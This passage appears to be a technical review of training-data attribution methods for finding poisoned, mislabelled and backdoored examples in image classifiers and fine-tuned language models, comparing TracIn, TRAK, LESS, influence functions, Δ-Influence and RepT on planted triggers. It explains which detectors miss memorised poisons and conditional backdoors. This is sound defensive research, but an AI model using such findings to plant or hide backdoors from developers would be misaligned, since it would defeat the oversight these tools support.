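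Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds. At first, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow", since both are animals. Later it hurt, because the network had to separate the two. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern, and leaving an example out of training for a short period did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked. Damped influence functions computed over the course of training showed the same trend, so the change of sign is a reason to look at several checkpoints but not, by itself, a reason to use sampling.

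However, estimates from a finite sample of models are noisy. With 50 independent models, as in the OpenAI case study, two unrelated loss traces have a typical chance correlation of about 0.14. Among 4,500 clean examples, the largest chance correlation would be close to 0.5, and a poisoned example would have to exceed that to reach the top of the list. With 2,000 independent draws, this threshold falls to about 0.08, but successive steps of a Langevin chain are far from independent, so the real threshold is higher.

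## Gradient similarity and the choice of what to measure

To first order, a posterior covariance is the product of the query's gradient, a matrix and the training example's gradient. Influence functions have the same form, and so do several popular methods that do not start from a posterior. For all of them,

$$\text{score}_i=\nabla B(q;\theta)^\top M\,g_i .$$

When $B$ is a loss, a positive score means that example $i$ supports the behaviour. When $B$ is a logit, programs usually flip the sign. The matrix $M$ converts a training example's gradient into a change in the parameters. If $M$ is the identity, the parameters move along that gradient. If $M$ is the inverse curvature, they move further in flat directions than in steep ones, as they would if training continued to a new minimum.

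### From the dot product to TRAK

The simplest score uses the identity matrix and the final model's gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls it GradDot and warns that it overestimates the influence of outliers with very large gradients. Dividing this score by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine, which does not depend on how large the gradients are.

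Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived TracIn by following the query's loss through training. When SGD takes a step of size $\eta_t$ on example $i$, the parameters move by $-\eta_t g_i$, so the query's loss falls by about $\eta_t\nabla B^\top g_i$. TracIn adds up these falls:

$$\text{TracIn}_i=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla B(q;\theta_t)^\top g_i(\theta_t).$$

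The predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 on a network with 240,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits. Developers rarely save the parameters at every step, so the practical version scores each training example at a few saved checkpoints and adds up its scores.

TracIn measures how much each example contributed to the model's behaviour during training, which can differ from the effect of deleting that example. Suppose the nine poisons are the only data, there is no prior, and training moves the weight $w$ from 0 to 1. TracIn assigns each poison a ninth of the rise. Deleting any one poison would change nothing, because the other eight would still move $w$ to 1, and an influence function at the final weight gives each poison a score of zero. TracIn's scores are more useful to a developer who wants to find every copy. Pruthi and colleagues make the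 same argument about near-copies in general.

*LESS* (2024) adapts this approach to models trained with Adam. It was designed to choose the most useful 5% of an instruction dataset for a target task, but its score can also be used to find harmful data. According to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), LESS takes the query's gradient and Adam's update for each candidate, compresses both by random projection, and adds up their weighted cosine similarities over several checkpoints. Adam divides each coordinate by its typical size, so $M$ is roughly diagonal. The update also includes momentum from earlier batches, so it isn't exactly a matrix times $g_i$. Computing the gradients for LESS took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and selecting the data took less than a minute.

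TRAK goes further towards an influence function. Park and colleagues treat the network as linear in its parameters and measure the log-odds of the desired output, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of an ordinary logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of $f$. After projecting those gradients down to short vectors $\phi_i$ and stacking them in a matrix $\Phi$, the score from one model is

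$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The standard Newton formula for logistic regression also weights each example in the matrix by $p_i(1-p_i)$ and corrects for the example's leverage. Park and colleagues dropped both the weighting and the correction because neither made much difference in their experiments. TRAK then averages over models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

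The projection can also degrade the influence estimates. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows, for a simplified statistical model, that projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ multiplies an example's influence on itself by about $k/d$, but multiplies the bound on the influence of unrelated examples by only $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is a smaller reduction. If the projection keeps one dimension in a hundred, the signal from the example itself falls about a hundredfold, while the bound on the noise from unrelated examples falls only tenfold.

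| Method | Matrix $M$ | Models that supply the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Identity | Final model |
| Gradient cosine | Identity, with both gradients scaled to length 1 | Final model |
| TracIn | Identity times the learning rate | Several checkpoints |
| LESS | Roughly diagonal, from Adam's running averages | Several checkpoints |
| TRAK | Inverse of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, after projection | Several models trained on random subsets |
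| Influence function | Inverse curvature, usually damped | Final model |

Researchers still use the identity matrix because it makes the computation fast. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) wanted to filter Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, to remove those that weaken a model's safety training. They removed the curvature correction from an existing influence method, computed gradients for only the last four transformer blocks, and stored 64 numbers per layer. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

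Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need curvature because they use the scores only to rank examples, but curvature can change the ranking too, as damping did for examples A and B. They chose four blocks by testing on maths problems whether gradient similarity to the training data predicted which new problems the model learned to solve. The AUROC was 0.684, modestly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

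### Representation similarity

By the chain rule, an example's gradient is $J_i^\top s_i$. Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs, and the training signal $s_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. For cross-entropy, the training signal is the prediction error. The query's gradient splits in the same way, with a behaviour signal $s_B$, so the score becomes

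$$s_B^\top\,(J_q\,M\,J_i^\top)\,s_i .$$

Representation similarity leaves out both signals and compares only the internal activations for the two inputs, by inner product or cosine. Li and colleagues show that the inner product equals, up to a constant, the rise in a linear output on the query when the model's features are frozen and one training step raises that output on example $i$, whatever its label. Two examples with the same input but opposite labels therefore get the same score, as they do under information loss.

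Representation similarity is poor at finding mislabelled data because it omits the training signal. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of them mislabelled, and used a separate set of correctly labelled images as queries. Representation similarity found the mislabelled images with an AUPRC of 0.216, against 0.198 for a random order. In a follow-up test, restoring the training signal raised its AUPRC from 0.218 to 0.337.

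For the image backdoor that Tailor and colleagues tested, the omission did no harm, because every triggered training image had the attacker's label. Representation similarity put 98.5% of the relevant poisons in its top 50. Surprisingly, the gradient dot product and TRAK did no better than chance, although their scores contain more information. They found 1.0% and 0.9% respectively, while a random order found 1.1%.

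### Why a memorised poison can score near zero

One proposed explanation is that the model had learned the poisons too well. With a logistic loss, the gradient of a training example is its output gradient times the residual, $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the example's label. The residual shrinks as the model learns the example. Suppose a memorised poison's output gradient has an inner product of 1 with the query's, and that of an unrelated clean image has an inner product of 0.05. If the model gives the poison's label a probability of 0.99 and the clean image's label a probability of 0.5, the poison scores $1\times0.01=0.01$ and ranks below the clean image, which scores $0.05\times0.5=0.025$.

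Inverse curvature should partly compensate for the small gradients of confident predictions, because those predictions also add little curvature. For example, if 500 poisons are the only examples with any effect in the trigger's direction, and each has an output gradient of 1, their total curvature is $500\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This total falls from 125 at $p = 0.5$ to 4.95 at $p = 0.99$. The following table shows the score of one poison at each stage.

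| Method | Score at $p=0.5$ | Score at $p=0.99$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50-fold |
| TRAK, one model | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 50-fold |
| Influence function, no damping | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 2-fold |
| Influence function, damping of 50 | 0.0029 | 0.00018 | 16-fold |

TRAK loses the compensation because it drops the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ from its matrix, and heavy damping removes most of the compensation from an influence function. In Tailor and colleagues' test, the damped EK-FAC influence function did very poorly, finding 5.8% of the poisons, but it did better than the dot product, as partial compensation would predict.

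Their test doesn't isolate the residual, because representation similarity also differs from the gradient scores in other ways. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) ran a cleaner experiment in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained image classifiers to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Models trained with the zeros classified every new zero as an aeroplane, while models trained without them were split almost evenly, so the 150 zeros caused the misclassification.

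Hammoudeh and Lowd tried four standard influence methods, and none consistently placed zeros among the five most influential examples. The zeros' training losses were often several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs. They call the effect of these small losses on the ranking a low-loss penalty, and remove it by dividing each gradient by its length. This improved every method, raising the AUPRC by up to 25 times.

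For most of the methods, dividing by the length of the gradient removes more than the size of the residual, because it also cancels differences in the output gradients. The exception is the representer-point method, which multiplies an inner product of last-layer features by the derivative of the loss with respect to the example's output. Hammoudeh and Lowd replaced that derivative with its sign, which removes only the size of the residual. This also improved the ranking, which is the most direct evidence for the explanation. In four published attacks on image, speech and text classifiers, normalising the final-checkpoint scores always helped, usually by about a factor of ten.

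Another way round the problem is to use earlier checkpoints, from before the model has memorised the poisoned examples. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's test with the zeros, methods that tracked the model through training did up to ten times better than those that used only the final model. Pruthi and colleagues had already noticed that gradients shrink late in training. On handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint did.

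For generative language models the evidence is indirect, and normalising may help less. A language model's loss covers every token in the response, so an example's gradient combines contributions from all of them. Suppose the explanation in a poisoned response contributes a gradient of length 1, and the wrong answer contributes a perpendicular gradient whose length equals its residual. The cosine between the whole gradient and the answer's direction is 0.67 early in training, when the residual is 0.9, but only 0.01 once the residual has fallen to 0.01. Normalising scales both contributions by the same factor, so the answer's contribution remains small relative to the explanation's.

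### Different questions and inaccurate answers

When two methods rank the same examples differently, one may be inaccurate, or they may be estimating different quantities. To separate these cases, Li and colleagues require three choices before defining influence: a behaviour measure, which is the quantity that should change; an intervention on the training example, such as deleting it or slightly increasing its weight; and a training process through which the model responds, such as one gradient step or retraining from scratch. Influence is then the expected change in the behaviour measure.

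Under this scheme, gradient similarity adds weight to an example and takes one step. An influence function adds an infinitesimal weight and moves to the new nearby minimum. Leave-one-out retraining removes the example and trains again from scratch. Li and colleagues call a difference in any of these choices a "specification mismatch". They use "approximation error" only for the gap between an estimate and the exact value of what it is meant to estimate.

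They measured both on logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single best solution, so the exact values can be computed. They trained it on 20,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and ranked 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 queries. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The hard margin is the logit of the chosen answer minus the largest other logit, and the soft margin is a smooth version of it.

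| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Deletion and an extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Deletion and an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |
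| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 38% |

The last row compares a gradient step with an influence function, whose rankings are almost unrelated over the whole list. The disagreement is less severe for a developer who reads only the top of the list, where the overlap is 38%, far above the 5% expected by chance. Loss and soft margin agree perfectly because each is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of the other, so the change that raises one most also moves the other most.

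Li and colleagues then fixed all three choices and compared approximate scores with exact ones. The approximations became less accurate as the intervention grew, for the same reason that summed influence functions fail when all nine poisons are removed. For single gradient steps, accuracy did not fall when the measured quantity was the logit, because the logit is linear in this model's parameters. Results were broadly similar for a small convolutional network, although its rankings for deleting examples and for giving them extra weight were nearly unrelated.

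The framework makes the choices explicit, but a developer can't use it to predict which behaviour measure will work. On the mislabelled photographs, switching from the loss to the logit of the correct class raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602. The same switch lowered the AUPRC of LiSSA, an influence function with an iterative inverse, from 0.535 to 0.421. LiSSA did best with the hard margin, at 0.587. Deleting the top 10% of TracIn's list and retraining improved test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the logit and by 1.1 with the loss. Li and colleagues could compare the measures because they had planted the errors themselves. A developer investigating a real failure would have to choose a measure by reasoning, or plant a similar failure first and test the measures on it.

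### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

The language-model experiments use ScienceQA, the set of multiple-choice science questions also used for the backdoored model. Each training response gives an explanation and then an answer. In one experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 ordinary examples, 500 with the wrong answer after a correct explanation, and 500 with the right answer after an explanation taken from another question. They trained LoRA adapters for one pass through the data.

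The experiments paired four attribution methods (gradient similarity, TracIn, TRAK and LESS) with four behaviour measures. Response loss is the average loss over all tokens in the response, and explanation loss is the average over only the explanation's tokens. The answer logit is the model's raw score for the answer letter, and the answer margin is that score minus the highest score of any other letter.

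The best measure depended on which part of the response was corrupted. For wrong answers, the answer logit and margin gave AUPRCs between 0.64 and 0.94, while explanation loss gave 0.11 to 0.13, barely above the 0.10 of a random order. For wrong explanations the order reversed, and gradient similarity had an AUPRC of 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. Response loss was better at finding wrong explanations than wrong answers, as expected, because it is an average over tokens and a single answer letter contributes only a fiftieth of the average in a 50-token response.

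Li and colleagues found the same reversal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With an answer-based measure, the best AUPRC for wrong answers was 0.960 on Gemma and 0.971 on Llama. With explanation loss, the best AUPRC for wrong explanations was 0.755 on Gemma and 0.731 on Llama.

They also used this data to test what representation similarity lacks. By itself, it found wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.100, the random level. Restoring both the behaviour signal and the training signal raised this to 0.984, and raised the AUPRC for wrong explanations from 0.102 to 0.509. These figures come from the best layers. In the last layer, the AUPRC for wrong answers was at most 0.557, even with both signals.

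In the earlier layers, restoring only one signal lowered the AUPRC for wrong answers to 0.052. That is about the lowest value possible with 500 corrupted examples among 5,000, so the score separated the corrupted examples from the rest almost perfectly but with the wrong sign, ranking nearly all of the corrupted ones at the bottom.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* also combines representations with gradients. It reports an AUPRC of nearly 100% on its own backdoor data, in which clean and poisoned examples were very similar. Methods based on parameter gradients did poorly on the same data.

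### The conditional backdoor

The backdoor experiment is harder because the trigger alone doesn't identify the poisons. The 500 harmless "Practice Set" examples contain the same note. Li and colleagues also attached one of four marker words to each label and each note, so the model couldn't rely on a fixed string. The next table gives the AUPRC for finding the poisons in Qwen3-8B's training data.

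| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

A random order scored 0.105. Explanation loss was bound to fail because a poisoned example keeps the correct explanation and changes only the answer. The answer logit was the right measure, but three of the four methods still scored below 0.23 with it.

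TracIn differs from gradient similarity mainly in adding up several checkpoints, which raised the AUPRC from 0.221 to 0.872. The improvement fits the low-loss explanation, although a model's features also change during training. LESS normalises its gradients and still did badly, so the overall length of the gradient can't be the whole problem. Part of the problem may be that the answer token's share shrinks in a long response.

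It is also unclear why the answer logit helps so much. It may be a better quantity to measure than the response loss, or its influences may be easier to approximate. Li and colleagues could not retrain the language model for every example, so they had no exact influences to distinguish these explanations.

Harmless uses of the note show whether a method detects the full condition for the wrong answer or only the note. The top 500 in TracIn's answer-logit ranking contained about 420 poisoned examples and 80 ordinary ones, with almost no harmless uses of the note. With response loss, about 3% of the top 500 were harmless uses. Representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.492, but its top 500 contained about 106 harmless uses, twice as many as a random selection would contain.

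Changing the query had equally large effects. TracIn's AUPRC with the answer logit fell to 0.061 when the query paired the triggered question with the right answer, and was 0.308 when it paired an untriggered question with the wrong answer. A developer therefore needs both the trigger and the bad output. Representation similarity never uses the answer, so it gave the same result for either one, but its AUPRC fell to 0.075 when the question had no trigger.

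Deleting the top tenth of TracIn's ranking cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5% and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. Ranking by the answer margin was equally effective, cutting the rate to 5.1%, though its top tenth contained only about 374 of the 500 poisons. The remaining 126 or so were too few to teach the backdoor. The top tenth of TRAK's answer-logit ranking contained about 98 poisons, and deleting it left the rate at 81.1%.

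Results between these extremes were unstable. Deleting the examples ranked highest by representation similarity gave an average rate of 56.8% over three runs, with a spread of 41 points. LESS with response loss found only about 57 poisons, fewer than its answer-logit version, yet its average after deletion was 62.0%, with a spread of 29 points. With three runs, one unusual run can change the average a lot, so TracIn's large, consistent drop is much stronger evidence than these intermediate figures.

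Li and colleagues repeated the ranking test on the two other models. Apart from the first column of figures, the table shows AUPRC.

| Model | Attack success rate | Gradient similarity, answer logit | TracIn, response loss | TracIn, answer logit | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 0.221 | 0.481 | 0.872 | 0.492 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.855 | 0.258 |
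| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.464 | 0.626 |

The answer logit beat response loss on every model, but TracIn's large advantage over gradient similarity disappeared on Llama. Llama had also learned the backdoor less well, so its poisons probably still had larger residuals at the end of training. That would explain why the final model's gradients were about twice as useful on Llama, but the three models differ in too many ways to test this explanation. TracIn also separated the two kinds of trigger less well on Llama, where harmless uses made up 19% of its top 500. Representation similarity did best on Llama, but its AUPRC varied by more than 0.2 between runs on all three models.

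These results don't show that TracIn is a generally reliable detector. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes a way to save compressed gradients during training, which added 2.6% to the training time of a billion-parameter model. On planted backdoors and mislabelled data, gradient attribution did not beat representation similarity or even gradient length, which was almost useless on ScienceQA.

### What this implies for a Laplace posterior

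Li and colleagues did not test a Laplace posterior on the language models and used an inverse Hessian only on images. Of the methods they tested on language models, TRAK is the closest to a Laplace posterior, but it drops the confidence weights that would partly restore a memorised poison's score. TRAK's low AUPRC is therefore weak evidence against a full Laplace posterior.

The lesson about behaviour measures still applies, because a Laplace posterior provides only the matrix $M$, and the developer has to choose $B$. Suppose a query's gradient has one part for the explanation and one for the answer, and the curvature doesn't link them. If $B$ is the explanation loss, its gradient in the answer's direction is zero, and multiplying by the inverse of any such curvature leaves it at zero. A more accurate inverse would improve the estimate of influence on the explanation, but it still wouldn't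 measure influence on the answer.

The remedy adds little computation for methods that sample from the posterior. Each sampled model already computes the answer's logit when it processes the query, so the program can record the logit instead of the response loss. It could also record each training example's loss on the answer token alone, but the score would then describe the effect of giving extra weight to that token rather than to the whole example. Behaviours without a single answer token, such as flattery, need another differentiable measure, for example a direction in the model's activations.

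The small residuals of memorised poisons also affect a Laplace posterior at the final checkpoint. Curvature could compensate for them, but the usual heavy damping removes much of this effect. One could compute posterior-based scores at several checkpoints and add them up, as TracIn does with plain gradients. The memory-perturbation equation permits this because it does not require training to have reached a minimum. Li and colleagues' data would be good for testing the approach, with the answer logit as the measure and the 500 harmless triggers as controls.

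## Results on planted poisons and backdoors

The most direct test of a posterior-based score on a planted backdoor uses images. Tailor and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-9, on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 after altering 1% of them. In each of the ten classes, they added a 3×3 black-and-white pattern, different for each class, to the bottom-right corner of 50 images and changed the labels to the next class, so a patched cat was labelled "deer". The trained network gave the attacker's label to nearly all patched test images and was as accurate as before on ordinary ones. They then tested how well each method could find, for each of 100 patched test images, the 50 training images with the same pattern.

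| Method | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Representation similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Random order | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |

Information loss, which scores examples by how much removing them would widen the posterior at the query, found every poison. Information gain missed about one in forty, perhaps because it gives lower scores to further copies of a poison it has already found. Its faster approximation did equally well.

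The methods probably searched only one class of about 5,000 images, which would have made the poisons easier to find. Fifty random draws from all 50,000 images would find 0.1% of the poisons on average, not the reported 1.1%, and both random scores fit a pool of about 5,000. Tailor and colleagues also kept most of the set-up from their removal experiment, in which methods could choose only training images of the query's class. If the class searched here was everything labelled "deer", the 50 poisons were almost the only cats in it, and a method could have found them by the animal as well as by the pattern.

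The result also doesn't show that finding these poisons requires a posterior approximation. Representation similarity uses no gradients or curvature, yet it missed fewer than one poison per query on average.

### Similar gradients, opposite results

Information loss and TRAK both take output gradients from the final network and compress them with the same kind of random projection. Information loss found all 50 poisons, while TRAK found about half a poison per query on average, so the compression is unlikely to be the reason TRAK did poorly.

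The most likely cause of the gap is that memorised poisons have small residuals, which lower their scores under TRAK and the gradient dot product but do not affect their information scores. Tailor and colleagues did not test this explanation, though the table is consistent with it. TRAK found no more poisons than chance would, but its highest-ranked poison usually ranked much higher than expected by chance. This would happen if the network had not quite memorised a few poisons, which therefore kept large residuals and ranked near the top, while the rest ranked low.

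The choice of logit could also matter. Tailor and colleagues differentiate the logit of the query's "ground-truth class", but neither the main text nor the appendix specifies whether this means "cat" or "deer" for a patched cat. The choice would not affect the information scores, which ignore the sign of an example's effect, but TRAK, the dot product and the influence function keep the sign. If these three methods measured support for "cat", the poisons would count as opponents and fall to the bottom of the list. The wrong logit can't be the whole explanation, however, because a complete reversal would have kept poisons out of the top ranks, and the influence function's reciprocal rank of 0.504 means that it often put one first or second.

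Tailor and colleagues also rescaled the network before computing output gradients, in a way that preserves its predictions but changes how much each layer counts. It isn't clear that every rival method used the rescaled network. Running TRAK on the same images without its residual would show how much of the gap comes from the residual alone.

### Finding poisons and changing predictions

TRAK did no better than chance on the patched images, but it did far better in the removal test that Tailor and colleagues ran on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For each of 100 queries, they deleted between 200 and 1,200 of the highest-ranked training images, then retrained from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. Deletions based on TRAK caused almost as many misclassifications as deletions based on the information scores. On clothing images, the influence function came closest to the information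 scores.

The difference probably comes from the queries. The removal test used no trigger, and the training images that determine an ordinary prediction may include many that are hard for the network to fit. Those images keep large residuals, so the factor that hides a memorised poison may be useful in this test.

Neither experiment shows whether deleting the poisons that a method finds would remove the backdoor. Deleting those found by information loss very likely would for the pattern in question, since a recall of 1.000 means that no training image with that pattern would be left. But the 450 images with the other nine patterns would remain, and the network might still learn something general about patches in that corner.

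A third test by Tailor and colleagues ranked the methods differently again. They used each method to choose a small training set (a coreset) for 500 test images taken together, then trained a network on that set alone. With 500 training images, the influence function reached 23.2% accuracy and TRAK 15.7%, both well below the 30.8% of a random choice. Information loss, the best method on the backdoor, did much worse than information gain. The influence methods did poorly largely because they chose too many images from some classes. Forcing them to choose equal numbers from each class helped a lot and often lifted the best of them above information loss, though not above information gain.

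### Influence scores that collapse

An influence function can rank poisons poorly and still contain enough information to find them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start with one test image that the attack affects and compute the EK-FAC influence of every training image on it. They then assign the test image a random label, alter it by blurring, rotating or recolouring, and compute the influences again. They repeat this for several alterations and flag the training images whose influence falls sharply in nearly all of them.

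Suppose a poisoned training image has an influence of 40 on the original test image and close to 0 on each of four altered versions. A clean training image might also have an influence of 40 on the original, but 35, 60, 10 and 45 on the altered versions. We can't tell the two apart by their influence on the original, but we can by how it changes, because the poison's influence falls on all four altered versions while the clean image's falls on two and rises on two.

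The new label does more than add noise. If only the label changes, from $y$ to $y'$, the predicted probabilities cancel out of the change in the query's gradient:

$$\nabla\ell(x,y')-\nabla\ell(x,y)=\nabla\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

The fall in influence is therefore the training image's influence on the margin, the gap between two logits. A margin also worked better than the response loss for tracing the ScienceQA backdoor. Trying several random labels checks whether a training image supports the attacker's label over many alternatives, not just the most likely one.

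Wenjie Li and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 on three attacks. The patch attack puts a small pattern in the corner of an image and changes its label. The frequency attack also changes the label but spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew leaves the labels correct and makes tiny changes to the training images so that the network misclassifies a particular test image. The CIFAR-10 attacks used 500 poisons, or 1% of the data. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, 125 poisons were enough, except for the patch attack, which needed 350.

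| Attack | Dataset | Poisons found, EK-FAC | Precision, EK-FAC | Poisons found, Δ-Influence | Precision, Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Frequency | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Patch | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Frequency | CIFAR-100 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
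| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Most of the flagged images are clean, even with Δ-Influence. By these figures, it flagged about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisons on the CIFAR-10 frequency attack. EK-FAC caught the same 500 but flagged about 17,000 images, a third of the training set.

Wenjie Li and colleagues deleted the flagged images, retrained the network, and counted an attack as removed if its success rate was below 5%. Δ-Influence removed all six attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. EK-FAC, TRAK and three detectors that don't use influence (two based on the network's activations and one on the frequencies in the images) each removed at most three. The activation methods often flagged very large numbers of clean images. On the CIFAR-10 patch attack, only 2.2% of the images flagged by the method that clusters activations were poisoned.

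The thresholds are a weakness of the comparison. Wenjie Li and colleagues tuned every method's threshold on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms, but a developer facing an unknown attack may have no labelled poisons to tune on. They report that a threshold of zero is generally a good starting point for their own method.

On the CIFAR-10 patch attack, changing only the label found 97.5% of the poisons with 4.0% precision, while changing only the image found 68.9% with 14.4% precision. Changing both gave higher recall and precision than either change alone. So the label change finds most of the poisons, as expected if the margin is what matters, and the image changes mainly reduce the number of clean images flagged.

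Combining influence scores over several affected test images can make them more precise. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, EK-FAC and Δ-Influence each removed all three attacks, but EK-FAC flagged more clean images. On the patch attack, its precision was 22.1% with one affected test image. When Wenjie Li and colleagues used ten and kept only the training images that scored highly for nearly all of them, precision rose to 48.9%. Δ-Influence had a precision of 49.0% with one test image and 67.2% with ten. A developer who already has the trigger can make as many affected inputs as needed, so plain influence scores combined over many of them may be nearly as good as Δ-Influence.

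### When a fifth of the poisons is enough

On the CIFAR-10 version of Witches' Brew, Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisons. Its AUROC was 0.38, worse than a random order, while the frequency-based detector's was 0.98. Yet when Wenjie Li and colleagues deleted the examples Δ-Influence had flagged and retrained, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, whereas it stayed at 100% when they deleted the other 403 poisons instead. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where the flagged set contained 62.4% of the poisons.

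They conclude that a few of the poisons cause nearly all of this attack's effect and that Δ-Influence identifies them. That may well be true, but at 3.3% precision, the flagged set contained about 2,800 clean images as well as the 97 poisons, whereas the other deletion removed only poisons. Some of those clean images may have helped to push the target image into the wrong class. Deleting the 97 poisons alone would have shown whether removing the clean images mattered. The rates also rest on very few cases, because each Witches' Brew attack has one target image and the results are averages over three random seeds.

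By contrast, a developer has to delete nearly all of the frequency attack's poisons to remove it, according to Wenjie Li and colleagues. The same recall can therefore be more than enough to remove one attack but too low to remove another, and a developer who doesn't know which attack was used has to retrain the model to find out whether the deletions were enough.

Wenjie Li and colleagues searched for Witches' Brew poisons using a known poison as the query instead of the misclassified test image. On CIFAR-100, this found 84.0% of the poisons and stopped the attack. On CIFAR-10, it found 8.4%, and the attack still succeeded every time. Witches' Brew changes each poisoned image differently, so one poison need not have much influence on another even if both influence the target.

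### Language models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduces representation gradient tracing (RepT), which describes each example with two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which indicates how the model's internal state would have to change to begin that response. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vector and the query's. It uses information about the response, which plain representation similarity ignores, but doesn't need gradients for the model's weights.

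The tests used three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. One used the "TY" backdoor, which after training changed the sentiment of the response on more than 99% of triggered prompts in all three models. Another test mixed 250 harmful answers with 4,750 ordinary examples and had no trigger. A third mixed 900 ordinary examples with 100 that gave the chemical symbol for silver as Na. These are the AUPRC scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

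| Method | Backdoor, 5% of data | Harmful answers, 5% of data | False fact, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.656 |
| TracIn | 0.066 | 0.261 | 0.702 |
| TracIn with normalised gradients | 0.078 | 0.561 | 0.471 |
| LESS | 0.113 | 0.728 | 0.330 |
| LoGra | 0.047 | 0.205 | 0.723 |
| RepT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

The gradient methods scored close to the chance level of about 0.05 on the backdoor with all three models, and their best score was the 0.113 in the table. They did much better when the planted examples had distinctive content, such as a harmful answer or a wrong symbol. The paper attributes their failure on the backdoor to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were.

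Small residuals can't fully explain TracIn's low score on the backdoor. Normalising the gradients more than doubled its score on harmful answers. According to the paper, short responses produce larger gradients, which distorts a dot product. On the backdoor, normalising raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.078. Rescaling a gradient doesn't help if the backdoor supplies only a small part of it.

RepT's perfect score needs the same caution as the results on patched images, because every poisoned example began with "TY" and no clean example did. A model that changes its tone in response to the prefix must carry some trace of it forward to the response, so the activation at the end of the prompt should separate the two groups well, but a text search for the prefix would too. The ScienceQA data of Zhe Li and colleagues would be a harder test for RepT because they include harmless uses of the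 trigger note. The responses also begin with a correct explanation, so the first token would reveal little about the wrong answer that follows.

RepT also needs less time and memory than the influence function. On Llama-2-7B with adapters, scoring took 0.37 hours with RepT and 20.11 hours with the influence function. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the influence function ran out of memory, but RepT ran, and 98.5% of its top 100 examples were harmful.

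*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for attribution on language models. It has no planted trigger, but it includes the kind of control that the "TY" test lacks. One version mixes fewer than 100 toxic, biased or otherwise unsafe examples with 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a second version, the ordinary data also includes safe responses, such as refusals, to prompts that resemble the unsafe ones. The table gives the AUPRC for each version, averaged over several sets of unsafe examples.

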